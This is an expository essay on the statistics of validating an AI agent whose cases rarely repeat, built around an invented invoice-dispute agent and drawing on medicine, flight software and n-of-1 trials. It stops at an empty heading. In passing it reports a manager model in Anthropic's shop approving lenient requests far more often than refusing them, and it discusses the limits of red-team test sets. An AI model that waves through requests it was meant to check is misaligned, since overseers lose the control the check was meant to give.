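# Validating an AI system when every decision it makes is a new case

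## What makes a case unique, and what can still be tested

Validating a system means gathering evidence that it will do its job acceptably once people depend on it. For most software and medicines, testers do this by trying the product many times under the conditions in which people will use it, counting the failures, and expecting about the same failure rate afterwards. This method works less well when cases do not repeat. Many AI systems now work as agents, which take actions over many steps instead of only answering questions. An agent that handles purchases, correspondence or patients' treatment will keep encountering new combinations of facts.

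In an extreme example from medicine, doctors in 2025 treated an infant, KJ, with a gene editor built to correct KJ's own variant of CPS1, a gene the liver needs to clear ammonia. CPS1 deficiency affects about one person in 1.3 million, according to *Building CRISPR-Based Gene-Editing Platforms for Personalized Medicine*, so there was no group of similar patients to try the editor on first. KJ improved, but *In Vivo Base Editing for Neonatal Inborn Errors of Metabolism* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) still classes the result as the experience of a single patient.

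The AI example is less serious. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a small shop in the AI company's offices run by a version of its model Claude. An engineer asked Claude to fix a price in advance for a large amount of onions in January. A second model, acting as its manager, proposed 65 cents a pound, and the two were ready to go ahead when another employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts for onions. Newer models may well be able to cite the law, but it is hard to imagine a test suite that would have included the request. Fortune (2026) reported that Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner in the project, has since put agents in charge of shops and cafés with no human decision-makers.

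### An invented agent and six terms

In this invented example, a catering supplies wholesaler uses an AI agent to settle disputed invoices. The agent can pay an invoice, refuse it, or refer it to a person. It receives a dispute over £4,180 for olive oil that arrived two days late. The contract allows a deduction for lateness, but the driver wrote that the warehouse gate was shut on the agreed day. The supplier threatens to stop deliveries just before Easter unless the wholesaler pays in full.

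| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Case | One situation in which the system must decide, with everything about it that could matter | The olive-oil dispute, including the shut gate and the Easter threat |
| Decision rule | The whole system that turns cases into decisions: model, instructions, tools and settings | The language model, the wholesaler's payment policy, access to the ledger, and the model's settings |
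| Reference class | The set of cases with which someone groups a given case in order to state a probability for it | All late-delivery disputes of the past two years |
| Exchangeability | The assumption that one could shuffle the test cases and the next case without changing their joint probability | Last year's disputes and tomorrow's, if nothing known sets tomorrow's apart |
| Marginal guarantee | A promise that holds on average over all cases from a population | At most 2 in 100 decisions are wrong across all disputes |
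| Conditional guarantee | A promise that holds for cases with stated features, at the extreme for one exact case | At most 2 in 100 decisions are wrong in disputes with foreign suppliers |

Most arguments from past cases to the next one depend on exchangeability. *On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2014) explains that an observer treats results as exchangeable by giving a run of them the same probability in any order. The cases need not be alike. In Dawid's example, a large group of students about to sit an examination differ in ability, but an observer who cannot tell the strong from the weak may still use the group's failure rate for any one of them. If the observer then learns that one student, Karl, is unusually bright, the group's rate stays the same but no longer applies to him.

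So the assumption depends on what the validator knows, and new information can invalidate it. For the invoice agent, the validator might learn that a supplier has a new owner, or that suppliers have begun to notice which excuses get them paid. Something similar happened in Anthropic's shop, where employees tired of pressing for discounts and moved on to other tricks.

A marginal guarantee, which holds on average over all cases, can be true but of little use. Dawid imagines a place where it rains every second day and a forecaster who announces a 50% chance of rain every evening. Over a year the forecasts match the weather, but on the odd days, when it always rains, they are far too low. In the same way, an error rate of 2% over all disputes could conceal a rate of 30% among disputes with foreign suppliers. If those make up one dispute in twenty, they account for 1.5 of the 2 percentage points.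 Conformal prediction gives a marginal guarantee. It turns any model's output into a set of answers that contains the right one at a chosen average rate.

### Described fully, every case is new

The olive-oil dispute is unique when every detail is included, but so was every dispute that the wholesaler's clerks settled in the thirty years before the agent arrived. When the olive-oil dispute is described only as "a late-delivery dispute", it has happened hundreds of times. Dawid illustrates this with the risk that a man named Sam will die within twelve months. An insurer can match Sam with people of the same age, sex, smoking habits, diet and physical activity, and use their death rate. Each further detail makes the match closer but the group smaller, until it contains only Sam.

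Whether a case is unique depends on more than wording, because a description can leave out something that changes the right decision. In Anthropic's shop, the manager model treated the onion contract as bulk sourcing and suggested the same arrangement for other goods. Bulk sourcing is ordinary and has plenty of precedent, but this contract was illegal because the goods were onions.

Describing a case more coarsely makes statistics available again, but different descriptions can give different success rates. Suppose the invoice agent has been right in 97% of late-delivery disputes, in 88% of disputes with this supplier, and in 71% of disputes where the driver's note contradicts the warehouse's. The olive-oil case belongs to all three classes, and no earlier dispute had all three features, so it is unclear which figure applies.

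This is the reference class problem, which the logician John Venn discussed in the 1860s. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, state it formally. A case e belongs to two classes, S₁ and S₂, neither of which contains the other, and the outcome F has a different frequency in each: Pr[F | S₁] ≠ Pr[F | S₂]. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the most specific class for which reliable data exist. That helps when one class contains the other, but not for the olive oil, because "this supplier" and "contradictory notes" only overlap. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that the problem arises under the other main interpretations of probability as well as the one that defines it as a frequency.

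Doctors meet the same difficulty in practice. Stern (2010), in *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem*, points out that statistical tools for predicting a patient's risk can each be valid and still give one patient very different numbers, because they use different risk factors and so place the patient in different groups. Dawid calls the value these numbers would converge to as the tools took in more detail the "deep" risk, but finds no clear reason to expect such a value to exist and little evidence that it does. The evidence would be hard to collect, since the matching groups shrink as the detail grows.

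The position improves a good deal when the question concerns a model that makes many predictions. Suppose two auditors each build a model that estimates, for every dispute, the chance that the agent will get it wrong. Both models have passed every check so far, yet they differ by more than some margin ε on at least a fraction ε of disputes. Roth and Tolbert show that such a stand-off cannot last, given enough data:

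1. Split the disputes on which the models disagree into those where model A gives the higher number and those where model B does. At least one of these groups contains a fraction ε/2 of all disputes.
2. Within that group the two average predictions lie more than ε apart, so at least one of them misses the true error rate by more than ε/2.
3. Correct the model that misses. Its average squared error falls by a definite amount. Squared error cannot go below zero, so after a limited number of corrections the models must agree almost everywhere.

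Roth and Tolbert estimate that it takes about 34,000 examples for two fairly good models to end within 5 percentage points of each other on 95% of cases. That number is modest for an insurer or a hospital chain but out of reach for a wholesaler with 3,000 disputes a year. The examples must also come from the same distribution as future cases. Even then, two models that agree on 95% of disputes may still differ on the olive oil dispute, and Roth and Tolbert accept that no amount of data settles the probability for one individual.

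### Only one outcome ever happens

There is a second obstacle, which would remain even if everyone agreed on the reference class. Suppose the agent pays the £4,180 and the supplier goes on delivering. Had the agent refused, the supplier might have carried out its threat, or might have backed down and accepted the deduction. Nobody will find out. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. For a unit u (a patient, or a dispute), write Yₜ(u) for the outcome under one action and Y꜀(u) for the outcome under the alternative. The effect of choosing the one over the other is

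Yₜ(u) − Y꜀(u),

and an observer can see only one of the two terms.

Some questions about a decision can be answered without knowing what would have followed from the alternative. If the wording of a contract settles a dispute, for example, an experienced clerk can mark the agent's decision right or wrong from the papers. Not knowing the alternative's outcome becomes a problem when the right decision depends on how other people would have reacted.

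Holland describes two ways around this problem, both of which rest on assumptions that no one can fully test. One, which Holland calls the scientific solution, is to assume that something stays constant. Someone who flicks a switch and sees the light come on concludes that the switch caused it by assuming that the room would otherwise have stayed dark. Such an assumption is harder to justify for a living patient than for a light switch. Jang and Konigorski (2025), in *Personalized Oncology*, tried to estimate a drug's effect on one woman with metastatic breast cancer, using blood measurements from 59 dates over three and a half years. Her doctors had changed an earlier treatment because the disease was getting worse, which ruled out a simple before-and-after comparison. Only one stretch of 23 measurements, during which the doctors kept three drugs constant and added a fourth, looked stable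 enough.

Holland's statistical solution gives up on the single unit and estimates an average over many: give some patients the treatment and others the alternative, and compare the group means. That is what a clinical trial does, and it leads straight to the question of when an average licenses a decision about one person. Konigorski, Vedder and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization of Large Foundation Models for Health Interventions*, give three conditions, any one of which would let a model trained on a population prescribe the best treatment for an individual:

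- The treatment works for everyone, all the time.
- The model has enough information about the situation, and in that situation the treatment always works for everyone.
- The model has enough information about both the situation and the patient, and is complex enough to have learned the best treatment for every combination of the two.

For the wholesaler, sending the supplier an acknowledgement probably meets the condition of working always and for everyone. Refusing to pay the same invoice twice comes close to meeting the condition about situations. The olive-oil dispute would need the last condition, and the agent would have to know, among other things, whether the supplier was bluffing.

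Konigorski and colleagues think treatments that work for everyone are scarce. The other two conditions apply more widely but require a detailed understanding of the context. The last also requires a detailed understanding of the patient, whose response may change over time. The data needed for this hardly exist for rare diseases. Konigorski and colleagues cite a study of models that predicted how patients with schizophrenia would respond to treatment. Within the trial that supplied the training data, the models scored above 0.70 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. In other trials with identical treatments and similar patients, they scored about 0.5.

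The conditions are strict because they are meant to guarantee the best treatment. A decision can be good enough without meeting them, and a population average may be the best guide available even when it can't guarantee the best treatment. Konigorski and colleagues propose the n-of-1 trial, a randomised comparison of treatments within one person over repeated periods. This suits chronic pain but could not have helped KJ.

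Unlike a patient, an agent can be tested on the same case more than once. Brady Neal notes in a blog post, *The Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference*, that the fundamental problem disappears inside a computer program, because you can change the action, run the program again from the same state, and observe both outcomes. The wholesaler can therefore save the olive-oil case, delete the Easter threat, and see whether the agent still pays. It can repeat this test as often as it likes, but it cannot rerun the supplier, so it can observe the real consequences of only one choice.

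### The decision, the rule and the limits

Much confusion about whether someone has "validated" an agent comes from mixing up claims about different things. "Paying this supplier £4,180 is right" is a claim about a single decision. "In disputes like last year's, at most 2 in 100 of the agent's decisions are wrong" is a claim about the decision rule, and ordinary statistics can support it. "The agent cannot pay out more than £5,000 on one invoice, or £20,000 in one day, without a person's approval" is a claim about the limits on the rule.

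A claim about an agent's limits can hold regardless of which cases arise, provided that something firmer than the agent's own judgement enforces those limits. Anthropic gave its shopkeeper agent no access to a payment interface, so it had to go through a human to buy anything. The manager model was a much weaker check. Its own rules said that all financial decisions needed its approval, but it approved the shopkeeper's requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them.

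Even a firm limit bounds only the kind of damage it measures. The agent could be wrong about every invoice under £5,000 without breaching its cap on single payments. The onion contract had a baseline value of $260, so almost any spending limit that let a shopkeeper trade would have allowed it.

The validation steps divide in the same way. Replaying the saved olive-oil case, unchanged or with one fact altered, gives evidence about this decision. Evidence about mechanism, meaning why the agent succeeds where it does, also bears on this decision if the same reason holds here. Counting errors on a sample of disputes, checking subgroups, applying conformal prediction and trying the agent on generated disputes all test the decision rule, even though conformal prediction attaches its result to a single output. The threshold at which the agent must refer a case is a limit, like the spending cap,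 but choosing it takes evidence about the rule. Staged release widens the agent's use in steps, each depending on the results of the last. It bears on both the rule and the limits, because the wholesaler collects real disputes on which to judge the rule while tight limits keep losses from the agent's mistakes small.

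## Stating the claim and counting the cases it needs

A test can support a claim about a decision rule only if the claim is precise enough for the results to contradict it. No system is dependable in all respects and under all conditions, as the National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) points out, so a useful claim has to spell out what it covers. For the invoice agent it might read:

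> Version 4 of the agent, with its current instructions, tools and settings, makes a serious error in fewer than 1 in 100 of the disputes that reach the wholesaler in ordinary trading (95% confidence). A serious error is a payment or refusal that two clerks, each working alone from the papers, both judge wrong by more than £200.

The claim specifies a decision rule, a population of cases, a failure, a rate and a level of confidence. If the wholesaler switches to a newer language model, the decision rule changes and the claim no longer applies. An agent that referred every dispute to a person would satisfy the claim, so the wholesaler should also set a limit on referrals.

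It is easy to draw test cases from the wrong population. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, shows that a clean result on one population puts no limit on the error rate in another unless something links the two, because all the errors could lie in a region that the test rarely samples. Kaur, who works at a security company's research lab, compared two public sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 real user queries. Prompts within the test sets were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries, though the test prompts may be closer to what real attackers write. The wholesaler would make a similar mistake by testing only on summer disputes, when no supplier can threaten to stop deliveries before Easter.

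The claim must also define what counts as one case. Kaur's example is Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, an early model. The card reported that 4 of 328 prompts led to a response worse than a standard refusal. The testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the card doesn't give the share of responses that were worse than a refusal, which is the figure that matters to users.

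### What a clean run shows

Suppose the agent makes serious errors at a true rate p, and the wholesaler tries it on n disputes drawn at random. If the results are independent, the chance of seeing no error is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 300 clean disputes the bound is 0.99%. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so the bound for n clean disputes is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this shortcut to surgeons who have done a procedure more than 30 times without a disaster.

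The 95% is a property of the test. It means that an agent with an error rate of 1% or more would get through 300 cases without an error at most about one time in twenty. It does not mean that this agent has a 95% chance of having an error rate below 1%. The distinction matters when a team keeps fixing the agent and testing again. If ten successive versions all have an error rate of 1%, there is a 40% chance that at least one of them passes.

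A single error raises the upper bound on the error rate but does not invalidate the test. One serious error in 300 disputes gives a bound of about 1.6%, and two give 2.1%.

Showing a lower error rate takes many more cases. Kaur calculates that a 95% bound needs 299 cases without an error for a rate of 1 in 100, 2,995 for 1 in 1,000 and 29,956 for 1 in 10,000. A wholesaler with 3,000 disputes a year would take about five weeks, one year and ten years to collect these, and its clerks would have to judge every file. Showing that a new version is better than the old one is harder still. Kaur calculates that a tester needs about 3,700 cases for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5%.

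### When the cases are related

All this assumes that the 300 disputes are independent. But suppose they come from 30 suppliers, ten from each. If the agent misreads one credit note from a supplier, it will probably misread that supplier's others too, so ten disputes from one supplier carry less information than ten from different suppliers.

Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of cases in each group and ρ is the intra-class correlation, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) defines as the share of the total variance that lies between groups. Ten disputes from one supplier count as ten if ρ is 0 and as one if ρ is 1. With an assumed ρ of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, so the 300 disputes count as 300/2.8, or about 107, and the upper bound rises from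 1% to about 2.8%.

More disputes from the same 30 suppliers would help, but with ρ at 0.2, even an unlimited number would count as no more than 150 independent disputes.

Kaur calls the correction a first-order heuristic because it comes from a variance formula and doesn't produce a true sample size. A more principled method, the beta-binomial model, gives each supplier its own error rate. It yields a bound of about 1.8% on the same figures, so the heuristic is cautious here. Both methods need a value for ρ, but a run without errors can't provide one because identical results have no variance to divide up. The wholesaler would have to take a value from the agent's minor errors or from an earlier version's mistakes. If it had no basis for choosing a value, it could assume the worst, count each supplier once, and report a bound of 9.5%.

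An assumed correlation of 0.2 is not extreme. *Who Gets Named* (2026) put 120 prompts to language models 20 times each and measured a correlation of 0.258 between answers to the same prompt, so the 2,400 answers counted as only 407 independent ones. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of advice on industrial maintenance, has groups of about 45 questions built from the same rule. The correlation within these groups averaged 0.896 across 30 models, so several thousand questions counted as about 130 independent ones.

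### How much of the trade the test has missed

Even 300 independent disputes will not include every type of dispute that suppliers can raise. The Good-Turing estimate gives the chance that the next dispute belongs to a type not yet seen. Once the test cases are sorted into types, the estimate is the number of types that occurred exactly once divided by the number of cases. If 45 types occurred once among the 300 disputes, the chance is about 45/300, or 15%. I. J. Good published the method in 1953, reporting on work with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park. The purpose of that work was codebreaking, according to *Besting Good–Turing* (2025).

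The types already seen can be used to estimate the chance that the next dispute is of a new type if the disputes are exchangeable, meaning that any of the 301 (the 300 plus the next one) could equally well have come last. The last dispute is of a new type exactly when its type occurs only once among the 301. So the chance that it is new equals the expected number of once-only types divided by 301, and the figure for 300 disputes is nearly the same. *Forking* (2026) writes the same identity as a sum. If type y has probability p_y, the expected chance of a new type after n cases is Σ p_y(1 − p_y)ⁿ.

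With 300 cases, the estimate is rough. *STADS* (2018) cites a proof that its mean squared error is below 1/n, so the typical error here is below 6 percentage points. A guarantee quoted in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) is much looser, limiting the error only to about 30 points at 95% confidence.

The estimate shows what an overall bound can hide:

overall error rate = 0.85 × (rate on known types) + 0.15 × (rate on new types).

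If new types make up 15% of cases and the agent makes no errors on known types, an overall error rate of 1% allows a rate of 0.01/0.15, or almost 7%, on new types. With the 2.8% bound that allows for related cases, the rate on new types could be above 18%. The olive-oil dispute would be a new type if the wholesaler sorted disputes by cause, supplier and whether the delivery notes conflict, because no earlier dispute had that combination.

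The 15% depends on how finely the wholesaler sorts its files. If it records only whether a delivery was late, short, damaged or wrongly priced, it will soon have seen every type many times, and estimated novelty will be close to zero. If it treats the full text of each file as a type, all 300 occur once and the estimate is 100%. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, found the same dependence in recordings from body-worn motion sensors. Adding the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement turned 14 activities into 78 states. Under a still finer description, about 95% of the probability lay in states that appeared fewer than five times in the data. They got the same figure from 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis code.

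The description should therefore include only the features that could change the right decision. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) uses the estimate to judge how many new outputs further sampling would produce. It notes that sorting outputs by wording instead of meaning counts paraphrases as different outputs and so inflates novelty. The wholesaler should settle its types before the test, and could report the estimate at two or three levels of detail.

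Software testers have used the method for some years. In *STADS*, Böhme treated testing like an ecologist's survey of species. The collector is a fuzzer, a program that feeds generated inputs to other software, and each distinct behaviour is a species. If no input has yet caused an error, the first one that does will be a new species. The chance of a new species is therefore an upper bound on the chance that the next input exposes an error, as *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains. For the wholesaler this bound would be 15%, much worse than 3/n, but a fuzzer can run so many inputs that few species have appeared only once. However, the bound applies only to inputs from that fuzzer, and users may send different ones.

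Researchers working on language models have mostly applied the estimate to what a model contains. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) uses a smoothed version to estimate how much of a model's knowledge has not yet appeared in its outputs. Pal and colleagues come closer to validation. They propose measuring, before a system's release, how much of its future work its data barely cover.

### Failures too rare to find by testing

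Some systems need error rates far below 1 in 10,000. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) calculates how long it would take to test flight software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Such software fails about once in 10 billion hours, so a tester running one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, to see one failure. With 10,000 copies, the wait would be 114 years.

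They allowed one exception, for systems that receive inputs slowly but can process them quickly in testing. At ten inputs a second, as in flight control, the test takes 1.14 million years. At one input a month, with each test lasting a tenth of a second, it takes 16 days. The invoice agent fits this exception because it gets a dispute about every three hours and could work through a year's files much faster than they arrive. The supply of real disputes and of clerks to judge them limits how much the wholesaler can test.

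When a program can generate the questions, testing can establish low failure rates. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) reports that two small language models had no failures in 100,000 runs on several question templates. If the runs were independent, this gives an upper bound of about 3 in 100,000 on the failure rate for questions from such a template.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked a different question: after a period without failure, how long will the system keep going? For an observer with no prior opinion, they showed, the chance of surviving a further time t after a clean period t₀ is

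t₀ / (t + t₀).

Setting t equal to t₀ gives an even chance. By the same reasoning, an agent that has settled 300 disputes without a serious error has an even chance of settling the next 300 without one, and about one chance in eleven of doing so for a year's 3,000. Someone who wants to claim a million hours but can test for only a thousand must, in effect, already believe that claim before the test begins.

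*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the zero-failure bound to driverless cars. American drivers were causing 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that it does no worse, a driverless fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Waymo's driverless cars had covered about 270 million miles by mid-2026, but in public service rather than in testing before release.

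A clean run is also weaker evidence when failures are rarer. Kaur compares a model that causes harm once in 1,000 prompts with one that does so once in 2,000. The worse model is 77% as likely as the better one to get through 520 prompts without causing harm, so a clean run hardly distinguishes them. Kaur argues that for the rarest harms, developers should stop building larger test sets and rely on other kinds of evidence.

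### Adding evidence from before the test

Bayesian statistics can take that other evidence into account. The assessor starts with a prior, a probability distribution over possible error rates, and updates it with the test results. When the test finds no errors, however, the answer depends heavily on the prior, and few people can justify a complete one. Priors meant to express ignorance don't solve this problem, because different ones can lead to conflicting conclusions, as Winkler, Smith and Fryback warned in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002).

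Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. It grew out of work such as that of Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, who argued that an expert can rarely assert a reliability claim with certainty and should state a level of confidence. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied the method to driverless cars:

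1. The assessor states only a confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than some engineering goal ε. The claim to support is a looser rate, p.
2. Many priors agree with that statement. The method picks the one that gives the least confidence in the claim. After a clean run, this prior puts probability θ on the goal ε itself and the remainder just above p.
3. Updating this worst case on n clean cases gives

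confidence = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

If the assessor is 90% confident before any road test that the cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers, 69 million miles without a death are enough to support the claim for which Kalra and Paddock required 275 million. If the assessor is only 10% confident beforehand, the requirement rises to 476 million miles.

The table applies the formula to the invoice agent, with a goal ten times stricter than the claim.

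| Claimed error rate | Clean disputes needed, zero-failure bound | With 90% prior confidence in the goal | With 10% prior confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 83 | 569 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 830 | 5,710 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | about 8,300 | about 57,000 |

The savings in the 90% column depend on whether the 90% is justified. For cars, Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on simulation, formal checks of simple safety subsystems, and the record of similar products. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for using such a record. If n earlier products from the same process all succeeded, an observer who started with no opinion should expect the next to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight successful agents would therefore justify 90%. But someone would first have to show that each of the eight met the goal of 1 in 1,000, which takes about 3,000 error-free disputes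 for each agent. They would also have to show that the new agent is similar enough to the earlier ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing measure of similarity between software products.

The method also cannot support a claim stricter than the engineering goal, however many failure-free cases follow, because the assessor never expressed any belief about lower rates. A failure sharply increases the amount of evidence it needs. Zhao and colleagues consider a fleet with one fatality and a claim of about 4 deaths per billion miles. A classical test supports that claim after 243 million miles, while the conservative method needs 3.9 billion, even with 90% prior confidence.

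Like the zero-failure bound, the basic version assumes independent cases and a constant failure rate. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends the method to tests that may be related. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examined another danger, poor records, using a car's safety monitor whose log records each failure but not whether it was a false alarm or a missed hazard. It found that assessors can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions from such data even when they try to use it cautiously. The wholesaler should therefore log wrongful payments and wrongful refusals separately.

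Updates cause the most trouble for an AI agent, because its developers may replace the model several times a year. Zhao and colleagues consider a car that has driven 69 million miles without a death and then gets new software. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no less safe, all the old miles count and it needs no more. At 99% confidence, it needs another 19 million miles. At 80%, it needs 170 million, far more than the original car did, because the assessor now relies on a weak belief about how the two versions compare instead of a stronger one about the car's own safety.

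## Repeating a single case: n-of-1 trials and agent replays

We cannot tell from an error rate over hundreds of disputes how the agent will handle the olive-oil dispute. One way to learn about a single case is to repeat it. Doctors do this in n-of-1 trials, and developers can do it by replaying a saved case.

### Comparing treatments within one patient

Hogben and Sim presented the n-of-1 trial to physicians in 1953, as De Carvalho, Simões and colleagues recount in *N-of-1 trials in clinical research* (2025), but it made little headway until Gordon Guyatt of McMaster University took it up three decades later. Guyatt and colleagues published a trial on a patient with severe asthma in 1986. More than 2,000 patients have since taken part in published n-of-1 trials. A typical trial goes as follows:

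1. **Check that the condition suits the method.** It should be chronic and stable, with real doubt about which treatment is better. The treatments should start and stop working quickly. Asthma, insomnia and chronic pain often qualify. Cancer rarely does, as Jang and Konigorski point out, because the disease can progress too fast for repeated comparisons.
2. **Fix the outcome, the number of periods and the analysis in advance.**
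3. **Randomise the order within each pair of periods.** A coin toss decides whether the patient takes the drug or the placebo first. Pairing stops a slow change, such as the arrival of the pollen season, from favouring one treatment.
4. **Leave a washout.** This is a gap without treatment that lets the effects of one period fade before the next begins. If a gap would be unsafe or impractical, the doctor can ignore the first measurements of each period instead.
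5. **Blind the patient and whoever records the outcome**, usually with a placebo that looks identical to the drug.
6. **Set a stopping rule.** The doctor decides beforehand which side effects, at what severity, will end the trial.

Few trials manage all six. *Digital N-of-1 trials and their application in experimental physiology* (2026) describes PREEMPT, a study of 215 people with chronic pain. Patients in the n-of-1 group chose two treatments to compare, spent two to four periods of one or two weeks on each, and scored themselves daily on five outcomes. Some compared drugs with massage or meditation, which no one could disguise.

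### Why one comparison is not enough

The statistician Stephen Senn has argued that researchers are too quick to sort patients into "responders" and "non-responders" after trying a treatment once. Suppose 100 patients each take a drug for one period and a placebo for another, and 60 do better on the drug. Perhaps the drug always helps those 60 and never helps the other 40. Or perhaps all 100 patients are alike, and on any one comparison each has a 60% chance of doing better on the drug. A single comparison gives the same result either way, but repeating it separates the two explanations:

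| Explanation | Better on the drug both times | Once | Neither time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drug always helps 60 patients and never helps 40 | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| Each patient has a 60% chance of doing better every time | 36 | 48 | 16 |

A doctor has something to personalise only under the first explanation. Daza (2026), in *A Primer on Digital Health N-of-1 Studies and Single-Case Designs*, calls what the trial estimates a recurring individual treatment effect. It is an average over the periods of one person's trial, so it means little unless the effect recurs.

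The same ambiguity affects agents. If the invoice agent gets 30% of a set of disputes wrong, it may fail every time on 30% of them, or it may have a 30% chance of failing on each. In the first case, the wholesaler could identify those disputes and send them to a clerk, but in the second there would be no such group to identify.

### A trial with four pairs

Suppose a patient with chronic pain completes four pairs of periods. In each pair the doctor subtracts the average pain score on the drug from the average on the placebo, and the differences are 2, 1, 3 and 2 points on a ten-point scale. Their mean is 2 and their standard deviation is 0.82, so the standard error is 0.82/√4 = 0.41. With four differences, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 3.18:

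2 ± 3.18 × 0.41, or about 0.7 to 3.3 points.

The interval excludes zero, and the matching t-test gives a p-value of about 0.02. But this calculation assumes that the differences are independent and roughly follow a bell curve, and that no effect carries over between periods. Four numbers are too few to check these assumptions. Measurements from one person often resemble the previous ones, which can make the interval too narrow or too wide. De Carvalho and colleagues cite a review of published medical n-of-1 trials in which about 84% ignored this problem.

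A randomisation test relies only on the coin tosses. If the drug made no difference, each pair would have given a difference of the same size whichever treatment came first, and the coin toss would have decided only its sign. Four tosses allow 2⁴ = 16 equally likely patterns of signs. The observed pattern, with every difference in the drug's favour, is one of the two most extreme, so the two-sided p-value is 2/16 = 0.125. That is the lowest possible value with four pairs, even if the drug eliminates the pain. The minimum is 0.063 with five pairs and 0.031 with six, so a doctor who wants a p-value below 0.05 without the extra assumptions has to plan for at least six pairs.

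The choice of analysis can matter even in a longer trial. Daza describes one in which two researchers experimented on themselves to see whether lack of sleep raises blood sugar. Each of the eight periods began with either a normal night or a short one of at most four hours, followed by two normal nights as a washout. Only one of the two researchers supplied enough data. The planned analysis found a slight rise (p = 0.023), but after the researchers adjusted their model, other factors explained most of the variation and the effect was no longer discernible (p = 0.66). The adjusted analysis may well be better, but they chose it after seeing the data, so neither p-value is strong evidence.

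### Adding what other patients showed

A patient's own results are often too few to give a precise answer, and other patients' trials can help. Suppose that in earlier trials of the same drug the average benefit was 0.5 points, and that the true benefit varied between patients with a variance of 1. The new patient's estimate of 2 has a variance of 0.41², or about 0.167. The pooled estimate weights each figure by the inverse of its variance:

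(2/0.167 + 0.5/1) / (1/0.167 + 1/1) = 12.5/7 ≈ 1.8.

The patient's own data get six-sevenths of the weight, so pooling changes the estimate little. After a single pair with a difference of 2 and the same underlying spread, the estimate would have been 1.4. Daza calls this method partial pooling, which lies between treating every patient as unrelated and giving everyone the group average.

The pooled estimate depends on the variance between patients, so that number deserves the most scrutiny. If it were 0.1 instead of 1, the same four pairs would give a pooled estimate of about 1.1. The method also assumes that this patient is exchangeable with the earlier ones, so a doctor who knows the patient has an unusual form of the disease has a reason not to pool.

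### Whether patients end up better off

The evidence that n-of-1 trials improve patients' health is weak. *A scoping review of randomized trials assessing the impact of n-of-1 trials* (Samuel, Wootton and colleagues, 2022) found twelve studies that compared patients in n-of-1 trials with patients receiving usual care, and eight of the studies had published results. Only one showed a benefit on its main outcome, which was parents' willingness to accept methylphenidate for a child with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. That study did not truly randomise the families, and it had eight-week results for fewer than half of them.

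The remaining results were mostly inconclusive. In a study of 51 people with osteoarthritis, pain and disability improved somewhat more in the n-of-1 group, but not significantly. The largest study recruited 446 people with an irregular heartbeat and lost nearly 30% of them. Its n-of-1 group had fewer episodes, though this was a secondary outcome. Some other studies found that patients took less medication or that families were more satisfied. Samuel and colleagues concluded that most of the studies were too small to detect a modest benefit.

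These studies measured whether the procedure leaves patients healthier, not whether it identifies the better treatment. A trial can identify the better treatment and still add little benefit, because the two treatments may differ only slightly for that patient, or because a doctor might have found the better one anyway by ordinary trial and error.

### Letting a model choose what to try

An n-of-1 trial can compare only a few treatments. Konigorski and colleagues propose choosing them with a model trained on population data, then testing them in the trial. In their invented example, Alice has 12 migraine days a month. The model estimates that regular sleep has a 32% chance of being the best treatment for her, magnesium 30%, less caffeine 23% and the drug propranolol 15%. Treatments above a preset threshold of 25% go into the trial, so Alice compares regular sleep, magnesium and a placebo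 over six two-week periods. The model's prediction is the starting estimate, and her own results update it as in the pooling calculation.

They would limit this according to risk. Patients could test supplements and lifestyle changes themselves, while testing common medicines would need a clinician's oversight. For surgery or chemotherapy, the model could only suggest hypotheses, and doctors would need evidence from conventional trials.

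The division of labour is sensible, but the example shows how little data one person provides. Alice spends only two periods on each option, so the model's starting estimate would still strongly affect the result. The six periods also fill all twelve weeks, which leaves no time for a washout. Alice will also know when she is keeping regular hours.

### Running the agent again on one dispute

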